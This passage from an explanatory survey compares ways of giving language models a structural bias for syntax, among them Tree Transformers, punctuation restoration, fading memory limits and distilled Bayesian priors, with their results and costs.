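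The study then fine-tuned Tree Transformers and ordinary BERT models to detect agreement errors. The training sentences fit two rules, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the nearest noun. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, BERT without pretraining had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 67.4, and the corresponding Tree Transformer scored 66.1. On sentences with much deeper nesting, the pretrained Tree Transformer scored 57.4 and the pretrained BERT 54.6. A model that always followed the nearest noun would score zero on the first test, so none of the models relied on that rule alone. However, a built-in tendency to form trees made almost no difference, since the trees have to be roughly correct to help.

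### Punctuation as a substitute for parsing

Commas and full stops often mark the edges of phrases and sentences, and ordinary text already contains them. Junghyun Min and colleagues reported in 2025 that training T5 to restore missing punctuation improved its results on tasks related to sentence structure. *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation* (Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to T5, GPT-2 and BERT, using about 300,000 financial news articles.

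All three models improved by 10 to 16 points at restoring punctuation. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on 17 other tasks, only 9 of the 51 combinations of model and task improved, two of them significantly. More than 20 got significantly worse. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable, T5 lost 8 points and BERT lost 6.

T5 also got worse overall when it trained on the same articles with ordinary language modelling, so the declines may be partly due to long training on financial news and do not prove that restoring punctuation is harmful. The lack of gains is more informative. A model can often place a comma using nearby words, without working out how the phrases on either side fit together, so it can also use a shortcut to meet the new objective.

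### Does forgetting help?

According to Mita and colleagues, a memory limit that fades during training gives better results on syntactic tests than either no limit or a fixed one. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that a fixed limit can help too, if it spares the most recent words. They multiplied the attention to a token d positions back by

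B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)), otherwise

E is the length of a buffer with perfect memory, n is the length of the context, e is Euler's number and α is the strength of forgetting. With a 7-token buffer, a context of 107 tokens and an α of 2, a token seven positions back keeps 57% of its weight and one sixteen positions back keeps about 35%.

Without the buffer, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text, and stronger forgetting made them worse still. With a buffer of three to seven words, forgetting improved both prediction and BLiMP accuracy. Thamma and Heilbron compared ten pairs of runs that shared their starting weights and data order, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain these results. The models with forgetting were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, which counts against the idea that forgetting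 makes models more human-like in general.

Researchers disagree about why forgetting would help. It could direct a model to nearby words, which would encourage the nearest-noun rule. Or it could force the model to store a summary of a phrase once the exact words have faded, which would work against that rule. An average BLiMP score cannot distinguish these explanations. Thamma and Heilbron also note that Mita and colleagues' improvement appeared mainly late in training, when the limit was mostly gone.

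### Distilling a prior

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths took another approach in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). Bayesian learners, which start from an explicit prior p(G) over grammars, need few examples but are hard to apply to ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning on many artificial languages to transfer the prior to a network. In outline, this means looking for starting weights θ that minimise

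average over grammars G from p(G) of: loss on G after brief training that starts from θ

The resulting network could learn formal patterns from limited data, as a Bayesian model does, and aspects of English syntax from natural sentences. This approach gives a model practice in learning new artificial languages, while bracket training uses only one. The method also makes the bias easier to study, because researchers can change the prior and repeat the training.

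The choice of practice languages probably matters a great deal. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network failed on every structural type in COGS after practising only with new word meanings. Yang and colleagues' comparison did not include a network with a distilled prior, so the effect of such a prior on the rules in PoSH-Bench is unknown.

### What the biases cost

| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
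|---|---|---|
| Brackets first | A short phase on generated strings | None |
| Tree-supervised attention | A parse of every sentence | None |
| Joint prediction of words and trees | A parse of every sentence | Up to hundreds of trees per sentence |
| Tree Transformer | About one more attention head | The same |
| Memory limit | Almost none | Almost none |
| Distilled prior | Practice on many artificial languages | None |

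Parsing 10 million words takes little compute, but the parser learned from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand, and many languages have few such sentences or none. The annotation also limits what the best result in Yang and colleagues' experiment can show about children, who receive no parse trees. The tree-supervised model's success shows that the syntactic information in the trees is useful, but not how a learner could obtain it without being given parse trees.

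It is also unknown whether the gains last at large scale. The billion-parameter model in Hu and colleagues' experiment trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, a small fraction of what developers normally use. The saving was about a third at both of the sizes they tested, or roughly 0.2 billion tokens for the smaller model and 0.5 billion for the larger. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a saving of a third would be more than 600 billion tokens, while a saving that stopped growing at half a billion would be less than 0.03% of the training data. Results from two model sizes, trained on different amounts of text, are not enough to decide between these possibilities.

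Ordinary Transformers also learn some of the disputed rules when they have enough text. GPT-2, which has no built-in trees, scored 95% on island constraints and 79% on question formation in PoSH-Bench, far above the small models. A structural bias is therefore most likely to matter where text is scarce, as it is for a child or a language with few written sources.
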